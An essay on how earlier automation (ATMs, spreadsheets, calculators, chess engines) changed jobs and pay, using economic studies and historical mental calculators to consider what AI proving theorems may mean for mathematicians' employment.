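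Even in the good century for jobs, the new jobs were in factories. British hand-loom weavers earned roughly twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820, and their pay kept falling, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026).

### Bank tellers, before and after the phone

Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and installed them faster from the mid-1990s. The machines took over two of a teller's most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. According to Bessen's 2015 article, the number of tellers at an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time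 getting to know customers and selling them financial products.

Bessen concludes that teller jobs did not decrease, but his figures for cities imply about 7% fewer tellers (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). It is also hard to say how many of the new branches were due to cash machines, because Congress loosened the limits on opening branches across state lines in 1994, which would have encouraged banks to expand anyway.

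Over a longer period the number of tellers rose. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a little over 340,000 today, nearly 30% fewer than in 2010, which would put the 2010 total closer to 490,000. By either estimate, there were far more tellers after forty years of cash machines than before, although total American employment had also grown a great deal.

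The number of tellers then fell. The Burning Glass Institute attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation, and finds that job advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that the number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects another 44,700 teller jobs, or 13%, to disappear between 2025 and 2035. Its *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034.

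Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, which in the formula's terms lowered the price of a teller's services. Banking apps gave customers less reason to visit a branch, so demand for those services fell at any price. In 2010, people could cite tellers as proof that automation preserves jobs because teller employment had held up for the previous forty years, but it declined over the next fifteen.

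### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Demand does not explain why pay sometimes rises in a shrinking occupation. The economist David Autor and the innovation researcher Neil Thompson, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), base their explanation on expertise, meaning scarce knowledge or skill that valuable work requires. In their model, an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and everyone in it must be able to do every task that a machine does not.

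A hypothetical town of 100 people has an occupation with two tasks. Twenty people can do the hard task, and 90, including those 20, can do the easy one. Only 20 people qualify for the job, so they can ask for good pay. If a machine takes over the hard task, 90 people qualify, and the employer can hire more of them for less. If it takes over the easy task, the 20 experts spend all their time on the work that only they can do, so they become more productive and their pay rises.

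*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) illustrates this with two kinds of office worker. Accounting clerks, who include bookkeepers, used to record transactions, reconcile bank statements and compile tables. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications, list it and compute prices. Computers took over much of both jobs. The accounting clerks still had to solve problems that needed training, but the inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. The table shows American employment and inflation-adjusted average hourly pay.

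| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. A theory based only on how many tasks a machine takes over would have predicted the same outcome for both.

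To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson used the vocabulary of official job descriptions to score the expertise of thousands of tasks without judging each one by hand. Experts have special words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a task probably needs expertise if its description contains rare words that occur mostly in one subject. "Elasticity" scores high because it is rare and occurs mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it scores lower because it appears in law, medicine and journalism.

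Autor and Thompson then compared the US government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The two sets word even the same task differently, so the researchers used a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They treated a 1977 task as retained if it had a close enough match in 2018, and as removed if it didn't. They treated a 2018 task without a match in 1977 as new. They combined the results with data on pay and employment in 303 occupations that cover nearly all American civilian workers.

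An occupation's pay rose by about 18% for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely occupations differ from one another) by which its average expertise increased. But a rise in expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5% fewer jobs over a decade, relative to other occupations. Separately from expertise, a 10% increase in an occupation's number of tasks went with about 3% higher pay and 14% more jobs.

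These are correlations, and something else could have changed both the tasks and the pay. As a stronger test, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Routine tasks follow explicit rules, so computers were likely to take them over. Pay later fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

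### How far to trust the expertise theory

The evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on jobs. In the routine-task test, the predicted fall in employment was close to zero until Autor and Thompson removed four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and operators of lathes and similar machines. They removed these because their model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks a machine can't do. But mathematicians who fear the fate of human computers are worried about this kind of collapse.

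The model also does not fully match the case of the accounting clerks. In the imaginary town, the same 20 people can do the job before and after the machine takes the easy task, so a higher barrier to entry does not explain why half a million clerks' jobs disappeared. In the model, the hardest task determines who can enter, but the data measure the average difficulty of an occupation's tasks, which rises when an easy task disappears.

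Autor and Thompson concede in a footnote that the clerks' numbers might have fallen because employers had all the bookkeeping they needed. By the earlier formula, if software doubled a clerk's output and e was a little under 0.5, employment would fall to roughly 69% of its old level, as it did. The true value of g is unknown, so this match shows only that the explanation is possible. Online shopping could likewise account for much of the growth in inventory clerks, since it required enormous warehouses whether or not the work in them was expert.

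Average pay can also mislead, because it rises when the least skilled clerks lose their jobs, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from actual raises but could not do so precisely. The 39% rise in accounting clerks' average pay after 1980 therefore does not mean that someone already working as a clerk in 1980 could have expected a raise of that size.

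The vocabulary measure underrates technical work when the description uses ordinary words, as with a physicist who "devises procedures for physical testing of materials". This matters for mathematicians, who have built much of their vocabulary by giving technical meanings to ordinary words such as group, ring, field and normal. The study's numerical estimates should therefore be applied to them with care, though it is still useful to ask which tasks disappear. Autor and Thompson call their results illustrative rather than definitive.

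### Accountants, engineers and taxi drivers

A task can be the expert part of one job and a chore in another. Before VisiCalc, the first popular electronic spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979, businesses kept their forecasts on large sheets of paper. Changing one figure meant erasing and recalculating every total that depended on it. Bookkeepers were paid partly to do this accurately, but the same arithmetic slowed down accountants who had to advise on a loan or a merger. A spreadsheet recalculates every total immediately, so an accountant could try forecasts with higher wages or lower sales in the same afternoon.

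The United States had several hundred thousand more accountants in 2018 than in 1980, but about 510,000 fewer jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Businesses already had nearly all the arithmetic they wanted done, but they wanted much more financial advice. The spreadsheet explains only part of the increase in accountants, because economic growth and the expansion of tax and accounting rules would also have created work for them.

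Calculators also replaced the slide rule, which engineers had used for most everyday calculations. A slide rule has scales on which the distance to each number is proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along another so that the two distances add up, and reads off 6. The answer is accurate to about three digits, and the user has to work out where the decimal point goes. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard introduced the HP-35, a $395 pocket calculator that did the same calculations to ten digits. Keuffel & Esser, the leading American manufacturer of slide rules, had stopped making them by about 1976.

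Slide rule makers lost their market within a few years, but the engineers who had used slide rules bought calculators and stayed in work. Calculation was one of their easier tasks, and employers paid them to decide what to calculate and what to build. One real drawback, which some engineers regretted, was losing the habit of estimating an answer first. Slide rule users had developed that habit because they had to place the decimal point themselves.

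Satellite navigation took over a hard part of taxi driving, finding the route. London's black-cab drivers must pass an exam called the Knowledge, which requires several years of memorising streets and routes. A driver with a navigation app can find an address in London on the first day. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites driving for Uber with GPS as an example of technology lowering the barrier to a skilled job. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that the number of drivers will rise and that pay will fall for those who had learned the streets.

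The number of people who drive passengers for money rose sharply after Uber and similar companies arrived. Navigation was only part of the reason, because the same apps also found passengers, took payment and let drivers compete with licensed taxis. The law matters as much as the technology. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, notes that the expertise a job requires can depend on licensing as well as on the work. London still makes black-cab drivers pass the Knowledge, but apps let other drivers compete for the same passengers.

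Early evidence on AI weakly supports the theory. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a 2026 study of job advertisements in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks. That period ended before AI could solve well-known research problems, so the study provides little evidence about people whose hardest task is the one AI might take over.

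### Which tasks AI removes from a mathematician's job

Calculators and spreadsheets could only follow written rules. In mathematics, people could write such rules mostly for routine work, and not for finding new proofs. Autor and Thompson (2026) explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* that earlier machines had this limit because people know how to do many things they can't describe. AI systems don't need those descriptions because they learn from examples. This is the main reason to doubt that mathematicians will fare as well with AI as they did with the calculator.

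For a while, AI mainly took over easier tasks, such as searching the literature. By October 2026 it was also solving open problems from beginning to end, and finding proofs is among the most expert work mathematicians do. So an occupation could benefit at first, when AI takes over its chores, but lose later if AI also does the work that required scarce skills.

Autor and Thompson describe the reverse order at Amazon. Its inventory software first took the thinking out of warehouse jobs, which made them easier to enter, and robots may now take over the physical work and leave fewer, more technical jobs. The order matters to people choosing a career, because an occupation may change substantially during the five years a graduate student spends training for it.

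The effect will also vary by seniority. Autor and Thompson argue that AI helps senior programmers, who can hand over basic code and concentrate on design, but harms junior programmers, for whom writing basic code was the expert part of the job. In mathematics, a professor who runs a large research programme may regard proving a lemma as a chore, while for a doctoral student it may be the first original work and the evidence a hiring committee looks at. A tool that proves lemmas could therefore raise the professor's output and lower the student's chances of being hired.

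Employers still need experienced people, and somebody has to train them. Autor and Thompson point to medical residencies and flight simulators, where beginners practise under supervision even though an expert or a machine could do the work better. A doctorate in mathematics is already similar. A student could learn a great deal from proving something that AI can prove in an hour. To allow this, universities would have to stop requiring new results, and funders would have to pay for training that produces no research.

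The effect on pay depends on which tasks are left. Suppose AI takes over proofs and mathematicians spend their time deciding which questions matter, building theories and explaining difficult work to one another. Few people can do these things well, so the profession might become smaller and better paid, as happened with accounting clerks. If the remaining work is mostly teaching calculus to first-year students, many more people could do it, and mathematicians' pay might fall, as inventory clerks' pay did.

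The barrier to entry would probably drop but not disappear. Someone who explains a proof or supervises a student must be able to follow advanced mathematics, which takes years to learn, but more people can follow a hard proof than can find one. The barrier has already dropped for some purposes. For example, the medical resident Shanmu Jin used ChatGPT to contribute a theorem without first becoming a mathematician.

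Inventory clerks' pay fell, but the number of jobs grew. Academic mathematicians might not see the same growth, because universities decide how many posts to create. If more people could do the job, each post might just attract more applicants. Universities also usually require a doctorate, which works rather like a licence. It would protect people who have one from outsiders, as the Knowledge protects black-cab drivers, but it would not make anyone pay for proofs that are available more cheaply elsewhere.

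### Whether theorems have buyers

In the hopeful version of the calculator story, jobs grow only if customers buy much more when the price falls. Theorems, however, are not sold one by one in an ordinary market. Universities pay mathematicians with money from students, governments and donors, and grants cover some research time. Since nobody pays a price per theorem, there is no measured price elasticity of demand to put into the formula.

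A grant agency with a fixed budget for mathematics comes closest to the case of e = 1. If AI lets mathematicians prove twice as many theorems, the agency gets twice as many for the same money and supports as many people as before. Employment stays the same only if the agency keeps spending the money on people. Because AI results already cost so little, an agency that mainly wanted results could spend most of its budget on computing. It would still need people to choose the problems, but perhaps not many.

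Universities are the larger employer, and their demand for mathematicians depends heavily on teaching. A department that has to offer 40 courses a year needs ten mathematicians if each teaches four and spends the rest of the time on research. If the university decides that it no longer needs their theorems and asks them to teach eight courses each, the department needs only five, even if student numbers stay the same and AI does none of the teaching.

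The argument that teaching makes mathematicians safe has a weak point. Teaching guarantees some jobs, but the number depends on how much time universities will pay for outside the classroom. Universities might keep paying for that time because research attracts good students and keeps lecturers up to date, or because they value human understanding for its own sake. A university under financial pressure might see a chance to save money by cutting it.

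Demand for formal proofs could grow outside universities. Companies that design computer chips and cryptographic software already use some, because an error can be extremely expensive. Most other software has no proof that it works, partly because writing one takes so much skilled labour. If AI made such proofs cheap, companies might order them for medical devices, cars and banking systems. The market for proofs could then resemble the market for cotton cloth in 1810, with many uses that the old price had ruled out.

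More orders would mean more jobs for mathematicians only if each order still needed one. Before a machine can prove that a program does what it is supposed to do, someone has to state precisely what that is, which people often find difficult. If the customer's own engineers learn to do this with AI, they will be able to do without mathematicians, just as bank customers with an app could do without tellers. Writing these specifications would also be a change of occupation for most pure mathematicians.

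A growing population keeps buying cloth because it wears out and everyone needs some, but a single proof about prime numbers or abstract spaces serves everyone who will ever need it. Demand for new theorems can therefore grow only if people keep finding new questions whose answers they want, and Tao worries that the fruitful ones are running low. There are also only so many readers. If a theorem that used to take $50,000 of a mathematician's time came to cost $1,000, a fixed budget would buy 50 times as many theorems, but mathematicians already find it hard to get a single paper refereed.

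## Mental calculators, chess players and skills that survive as sport

If universities stopped paying for proofs, people could still work on them for pleasure or in front of an audience. Schreiber (2026), in *Math in the Age of AI*, expects the routine parts of mathematics to become a recreation, as mental arithmetic has. The physicist Richard Feynman liked to show off by calculating in his head, and Schreiber thinks nobody regrets that the pocket calculator made this skill obsolete. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, had a great-uncle who could often multiply large numbers in his head faster than Smith could with a calculator. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, Smith writes that human calculators were once "very valuable as employees" and are now just a curiosity.

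Smith merges mental calculators with human computers, who worked on paper and made up most of the people whom offices and laboratories employed to calculate. Few mental calculators ever made a living from their talent, and most of those who did were entertainers. They are therefore a poor example of an occupation that a machine destroyed, and more useful as an example of a skill that people keep practising even though there is hardly any market for it. Optimists about mathematics usually prefer to cite chess, where a few players still earn a good living.

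### What audiences and employers paid for

Some of the best mental calculators earned nothing from their skill. One of them, Thomas Fuller, was held in slavery by a Virginia family. The psychologist Scripture, who surveyed calculating prodigies in 1891, recounts that visitors asked Fuller, by then an old man, for the number of seconds in a life of 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours. After a minute and a half he answered 2,210,500,800. A visitor who had worked it out with a pen told him the figure was too high, and Fuller replied that the visitor had forgotten the leap years.

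Free prodigies often started as children whose fathers charged people to watch them. Zerah Colburn of Vermont toured this way and later became a schoolteacher and Methodist minister. George Bidder, a stonemason's son from Devon, toured England as the "Calculating Boy" until wealthy admirers paid for his education. He became a leading railway engineer, worked with Robert Stephenson and served as president of the Institution of Civil Engineers. His talent helped when railway companies had to defend their plans before parliamentary committees, because he could check an opponent's figures on the spot. But his clients hired him as an engineer, and other engineers did the same job with a notebook. Mental arithmetic was one task in his job, so he could have lost it to a machine and stayed in work.

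Zacharias Dase of Hamburg came closer to making calculation his occupation. He went on tour at 15 and once multiplied two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds. The shows did not earn him enough, so in 1844 he took a post in the railway department in Vienna, but by the next year he had moved to Mannheim. He calculated π to 200 decimal places, a record at the time, in about two months. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the most eminent mathematician in Germany, recommended that the Hamburg Academy of Sciences let Dase do mathematical work full time.

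The work was a table of factors, in which a mathematician could look up what divides a given number. Dase started above six million. *A reconstruction of Dase's table of factors (seventh million, 1862)* (Roegel, 2011) dates the volume for the seventh million to the year after Dase died at the age of 37. According to Roegel's *A reconstruction of the tables of factors of Burckhardt, Dase, and Glaisher*, the three computed the tables for the first nine million, which came out between 1814 and 1883, and Dase had also done part of the tenth. Neither Burckhardt nor Glaisher was known as a calculating prodigy, so this was a human computer's work and did not require Dase's unusual gift.

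Jacques Inaudi, who had herded sheep in Italy as a boy, made his living by performing mental calculations on stage. Members of the audience called out numbers, and he repeated them and combined them. He also told people which day of the week they were born on. At one point his impresario had him practising to play baccarat, lotto and dominoes from memory at the same time, presumably because audiences were losing interest in arithmetic.

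### How Inaudi compared with shop cashiers

In 1892 the Academy of Sciences in Paris appointed a committee to examine Inaudi, and the psychologist Alfred Binet studied him at the Sorbonne. Inaudi was then in his twenties and had learned to read and write only four years earlier, so he had worked out his methods without seeing a sum on paper. To multiply 325 by 638, he split the numbers into 300 + 25 and 600 + 30 + 8 and did six easy multiplications, starting with the largest.

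| Step | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 600 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 25 × 600 | 15,000 | 195,000 |
| 300 × 30 | 9,000 | 204,000 |
| 300 × 8 | 2,400 | 206,400 |
| 25 × 30 | 750 | 207,150 |
| 25 × 8 | 200 | 207,350 |

The school method of multiplication starts from the units and leaves three rows of digits to add up at the end, which is easy on paper but hard to do from memory. Someone who starts from the left and adds along the way has only one total to remember, and knows the rough size of the answer from the first step. Inaudi also used shortcuts, such as multiplying by 587 by taking 600 times the number and subtracting 13 times the number.

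Binet found nothing very special in this, because people who calculated for a living did much the same. To check, he recruited four cashiers from the Bon Marché, a Paris department store. They were about 35, had only a primary education and had done arithmetic six days a week for around fourteen years. Binet also tested students from his laboratory.

In the addition test, each person looked at a column of 20 numbers, added the same number to each and said the answers aloud. Binet timed the whole column with a watch. The table gives the seconds taken by Inaudi, two of the cashiers and three students.

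| Number added | Inaudi | Cashier L. | Cashier R. | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 8 | 7 | 13–16 |
| 47 | 15 | 12 | 12 | 30–45 |
| 2,477 | 17 | 21.5 | 19 | 40–50 |

Cashier R. was faster than Inaudi with every number up to 47, and Inaudi was faster only when the numbers reached three or four digits. In the multiplication test, the store's best cashier solved one small problem in 4 seconds and Inaudi took 6.4, but none of the cashiers could multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads. Inaudi multiplied 32,978 by 62,834 in 40 seconds.

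Binet attributed the difference to memory. After hearing a string of digits once, the cashiers could repeat between seven and ten, which is about normal, and Inaudi about fifty. In a long multiplication, the cashiers forgot their partial results and had to give up. Their years at the till had made them fast at arithmetic but had not improved their memory for numbers.

The experiment was small, and it put Inaudi at some disadvantage because he preferred to hear numbers and Binet showed them to him in writing. The numbers also stayed in view throughout, as they would at a till. That limits what the experiment can show about memory, but it is the right design for judging what Inaudi's talent was worth to an employer, because a shop has no reason to make its staff multiply five-digit numbers without a pencil. The Bon Marché could train a school-leaver to match one of the most famous mental calculators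 in Europe on the sums it needed.

Tredoux (2022) describes a similar verdict on a calculating boy. The scientists who examined him decided he was no better at arithmetic than an able bank clerk, once they allowed for the time he saved by writing nothing down. Tredoux calls this somewhat obtuse, and it was as a judgement of the boy's mind, though a bank would not have thought so.

Paper was better for very long calculations. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit multiplications, so Dase's 54 seconds comes to about 0.8 seconds for each. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000, which Dase did in 8 hours and 45 minutes, or about 3.2 seconds for each. The extra time must have gone largely on remembering, and Gauss remarked that a skilled person with pencil and paper would have needed about half as long. Inaudi met similar competition after a show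 in a café near Paris, when a young man offered to race him using a kind of shorthand arithmetic. They finished together, though the young man had written down a few figures in pencil.

The talent was very rare, but little paid work needed it, even long before electronic computers existed. It seldom counted as expertise in Autor and Thompson's sense.

### Desk calculators, an abacus and Wim Klein

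Mechanical calculators spread through offices from the late 19th century, but for decades a gifted person could beat them in the right circumstances. For the 1940 presidential election, a local American radio station recruited Willis Dysart, a mental calculator who performed on stage and had left school at nine, to add up the votes. He gave each candidate's total and percentage much faster than rival stations could with calculating machines. But elections are rare, and stations without a mental calculator could still announce the result.

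A better-known contest took place in Tokyo in November 1946. The US Army newspaper Stars and Stripes matched Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, who worked for the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry, against Private Thomas Wood of the occupation army's finance section. Matsuzaki used a soroban, the Japanese abacus, and Wood used an electric desk calculator. Matsuzaki won four of the five events, losing only multiplication. When adding, abacus users see the new total as soon as they have moved the beads for a number, whereas Wood had to key in each number and then make the machine add it. In multiplication, the machine did the repeated additions automatically.

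Both men were using a device, though people tell this story as a victory for human skill over machinery. The contest took place nine months after the Army showed ENIAC to the public. An employer choosing between an abacus and a calculator would have cared more about how long an ordinary clerk took to become competent than about the champion. Japanese offices and shops had plenty of clerks who had learned the abacus at school, and many kept using it until electronic calculators became cheap in the 1970s.

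Wim Klein is the best example of a mental calculator whom scientists employed for his talent. According to CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, he had earlier performed in circuses across Europe, sometimes under the name Pascal. The Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam hired him as a scientific calculator in 1952, and after touring again he joined CERN in 1958.

Frans Cerulus, a young Dutch-speaking physicist, tested Klein. In CERN's *Remembering Wim Klein*, Cerulus recalls that Klein multiplied and divided faster than he could with a desk calculator. Cerulus then asked him for one line of a table that other staff had computed. Klein answered in a minute, saw that his result disagreed with the table, went red and got the same result again. Cerulus spent ten minutes checking it on the desk calculator and found that Klein was right. One of Klein's first jobs was to turn decimals back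 into exact fractions. He could see at once that 0.92308, for example, is 12/13 (Cerulus, writing many years later, gives it as 11/13). He knew the multiplication table up to 100 and the logarithms of the numbers from 2 to 100.

Klein is often called CERN's first computer, but according to Cerulus, two British women with mechanical desk calculators were there before him, doing essential calculations for the laboratory's accelerator. They had too much work, so the theorists needed someone of their own. CERN's first electronic computer may also have arrived before Klein. Beck (1964), in *Computers at CERN*, says that the laboratory installed this machine, a Ferranti Mercury, in October 1958, and *A human computer* (1967), a CERN text about Klein, says he worked in the Theory Division from November. Cerulus, however, remembers Klein arriving before the machine. Either way, CERN was already sending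 calculations to computers in England and France.

Beck's article explains why there was still work for Klein. A machine might do a calculation in a minute, but writing the program for it could take a month, and a physicist with a desk calculator could finish in three weeks. So people still did the calculations that were too short or too rare to be worth programming. Programming languages such as Fortran then made programming much faster. By 1964 more than 80 physicists and engineers at CERN were themselves using the computers, and the newer of the two machines did about 100,000 multiplications a second.

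Klein learned some programming and did quick checks. According to Symmetry's *‘Human calculator’ Wim Klein advanced physics, inspired others*, he also simplified problems before physicists fed them to the machine, because computer time was scarce. For a few years, then, the computer complemented his work. Robert Fountain, a British nuclear physicist and champion mental calculator, says that Klein had "a small window of opportunity". As the problems grew more complicated he could no longer cope, Cerulus writes, and was happy mainly when he could entertain people again. Other accounts say that he found it disheartening to serve as a mascot for visitors. He kept his job until he retired in 1976, so he never lost his pay to the computer. That August he found the 73rd root of a 500-digit number in 2 minutes and 43 seconds, and he went back to giving shows.

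### A sport without salaries

Fountain was 11 when he first saw Klein on television and decided to become the best calculator in the world. He won the first two Mental Calculation World Cups, in 2004 and 2006. The competition takes place in Germany every two years. Competitors add ten ten-digit numbers, multiply pairs of eight-digit numbers, calculate square roots, find the weekday for given dates and complete surprise tasks. Aaryan Nitin Shukla of India won his second title in 2024.

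Mental calculation is flourishing as a skill, and competitors don't mind that their phones have calculators. Klein's best time for the 13th root of a 100-digit number was 88.8 seconds in 1981, and by 2002 Alexis Lemaire had brought the official record down to 13.55 seconds. But only 28 people from 12 countries took part in the 2008 World Cup, and top competitors often have other jobs. Alberto Coto, who won that year, was a financial adviser and accountant, Fountain is a physicist, and Gert Mittring, who has won a rival championship many times, is a psychologist. A few performers make money from shows, books and television, as Inaudi did from the stage. If unaided proof survives in the same way, mathematicians will do it mostly outside their paid work.

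### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess is a more hopeful example. Garry Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5, and within ten years the best players had no chance against a computer. Leykekhman (2026) finds in *Lessons from Chess* that the game is nevertheless more popular than ever, though many people predicted it would die.

Player numbers support this. Chess.com, the largest site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts are idle and some people have several, but millions of people play online every day. The audience has also grown, though it has moved from newspapers to online video. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the top players, has 3.7 million followers on YouTube, while The New York Times dropped its chess column in 2014. Leykekhman observes that hardly anyone outside India, Uzbekistan and the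 chess world could name the two players in the current title match.

The prize fund for the world chess championship has fallen. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990. Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for $2.5 million in 2024, which was worth about a third as much after inflation. Leading players now also earn money from streaming, online tournaments and sponsors, so the title prize understates their income. Even so, these figures are not evidence that computers made the profession richer. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 grandmasters cannot live on prizes, and many teach.

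Computers helped chess by making live broadcasts much easier to follow. Leykekhman recalls that only grandmasters could once explain a difficult position, and they were often wrong. Now any viewer can see within seconds who is winning and which move was the mistake. But most of the chess boom had other causes. The internet let people find an opponent at any hour, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a wave of beginners in 2020. These would probably have helped chess even if machines had stayed weak, so the safe conclusion is only that unbeatable machines did not stop the game from growing.

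The best evidence on skill comes from Go. In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each actual move and after the move the program rated best, and they treated a smaller gap as a better decision. The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo beat the best professionals in 2016 and 2017. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

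A program did the marking, so a player who memorised a program's usual openings would score well without understanding them, which probably explains part of the rise. But the professionals did not lose their skill or curiosity when a machine overtook them. That is a good sign for mathematicians who fear that human expertise will decline, though Go players still had human opponents to beat, which gave them a reason to study the machine's moves. The study did not measure whether players stayed in the profession. Lee Sedol, whom AlphaGo beat in 2016, retired in 2019 and said one reason was that nobody could defeat AI.

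Chess players also had time to get used to the idea. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik expected programs to reach master level by 1975, and he was more than a decade too early. Leykekhman thinks mathematicians are at a considerable disadvantage because nobody expected such progress even a year ago. He also predicts that technology companies will soon leave mathematics alone, as IBM left chess after dismantling Deep Blue. This is less convincing, because other programmers went on improving chess software until it ran on a phone. Mathematicians would face the same competition from AI whether or not the companies stayed interested in mathematics.

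### Who would pay to watch a proof

People who cite chess are often claiming both that mathematicians will go on proving theorems and that somebody will go on paying them to. Chess supports the first claim fairly well. Smith expects unaided problem solving to become a hobby or a sport, and notes that people still sprint although cars are faster. A hobby would not provide a salary, but it would preserve the challenge. Jacob Tsimerman, quoted in Noahpinion, says that he does mathematics largely because he enjoys the challenge, and that many people might not want to do it if problem solving disappeared.

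Most of the income in a sport goes to a few people, because one broadcast can reach everyone who wants to watch and most viewers want to see the best. The United States awards about 2,000 doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year, roughly the number of chess grandmasters in the world. Smith puts the salaries of American academic mathematicians at $4–5 billion a year at most. To pay that much in prize money, sponsors would have to stage about 1,800 matches a year, each with a prize fund as large as the 2024 world chess championship's.

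Mathematics would also be hard to watch. Leykekhman quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's observation that a single lapse can lose a chess game, whereas one successful approach can make a mathematician's reputation however many others fail. A chess game produces a result in a few hours and any move can decide it, while someone working on an open problem may produce nothing for three years. People who watch mathematics on YouTube, on channels such as Grant Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown, mostly come for explanations and have no particular reason to care whether a person or a machine found the proof.

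Chess spectators care whether players have secret help, and organisers try to prevent it for their sake. After losing in 1997, Kasparov accused IBM's team of secretly giving the computer human help. Today players are suspected of getting help from computers, so tournaments search them for phones and websites close the accounts of people who use an engine. These checks are feasible because a game is short and takes place under observation. Nobody can supervise a mathematician who thinks about a problem at home for a year, so others would have to trust a claim to have solved it unaided.

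Some mathematicians want universities to reward unaided work. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, discusses a proposal by a mathematician named Weinreich that departments reserve posts for people who avoid AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion. Universities would then pay for results because humans produced them, as chess audiences do for games. Barak wonders whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that someone else had proved with AI. Allowing the citation would let the author benefit indirectly from AI, while forbidding it would force the author to ignore a growing share of mathematics. Barak adds that chess is a poor model for this kind of abstention, because players train with engines all the time even though they cannot use them during a game.

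A timed contest avoids these problems, and mathematicians have competed in contests before. In 16th-century Italy, they won jobs by challenging one another to solve equations. This gave them a reason to hide their methods, and for a time they kept the formula for solving cubic equations secret. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a modern contest with supervised papers and new problems whose answers the organisers already know. Like chess, it can continue even though AI has reached gold-medal standard. But its contestants are unpaid schoolchildren, and solving a set problem in an afternoon is a small part of what research mathematicians do. Such contests would preserve competitive problem solving, much as competitive arithmetic has survived.

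### What funders believe they are paying for

Chess has also never had to justify itself by its results. As Leykekhman puts it, no amount of opening analysis will give physicists a foundation for quantum mechanics. So when engines overtook grandmasters, nobody was relying on grandmasters for results that an engine could supply more cheaply. Mathematicians, by contrast, have long told governments that pure research eventually brings practical benefits, and a funder who believed this may now prefer to get the useful theorems from a machine.

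Leykekhman expects this difficulty soon. He thinks applied mathematicians are safe for now, because anyone who solves a practical problem can move on to a harder or more realistic one, but he expects that pure mathematicians will have to explain what they are paid for. They used to point to their publications and citations, which almost anybody can now produce with AI. They also used to argue that if even one per cent of pure mathematics proved useful, it would pay for the rest. Leykekhman calls that belief unsupported and expects funders to stop accepting it. His only evidence that they have already done so is that Dartmouth is not taking applications to its mathematics graduate programme for 2027–28, a decision that could have several causes.

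Smith takes a similar view of the output but draws the opposite conclusion. He doubts that most frontier mathematics is economically worth its cost. Since society pays for it anyway, he reasons that it must already be paying for human understanding, and that AI gives it no reason to stop. He also treats the $4–5 billion cost as trivial, comparing it to what Americans spend on bowling alleys or Halloween candy. He therefore expects mathematicians to keep their jobs as professional "math-understanders", even if AI can do everything they do today.

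The comparison with bowling shows the weakness in the argument about cost. Bowlers pay for bowling alleys themselves because they want to bowl, whereas mathematicians are paid by universities that have budgets to balance. An administrator who needs to save a million dollars will not be deterred because that is a tiny fraction of national income. Employers replaced human computers even though they, too, cost the country very little.

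Smith's other point, that society already pays for understanding, is stronger but hard to establish from past spending. Until 2026, a university that hired a good pure mathematician got theorems, teaching and human understanding together, so it never had to decide which it wanted. Smith says that most academic mathematicians work mainly as teachers, so their pay does not show that a university would keep funding research hours if they produced only a person who understood what a machine had proved.

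Leykekhman's argument has some historical support. Governments greatly increased their spending on mathematics during the Cold War, and in the United States the National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for graduate fellowships. The act's name suggests that a love of understanding was not Congress's main motive. The number of American institutions awarding mathematics doctorates more than doubled between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, and the number of doctorates awarded in mathematics and statistics rose from 160 in 1949–50 to about 2,000 a year recently. But universities were still awarding that many three decades after the Cold War ended, so they and their students evidently had other reasons to keep the system going.

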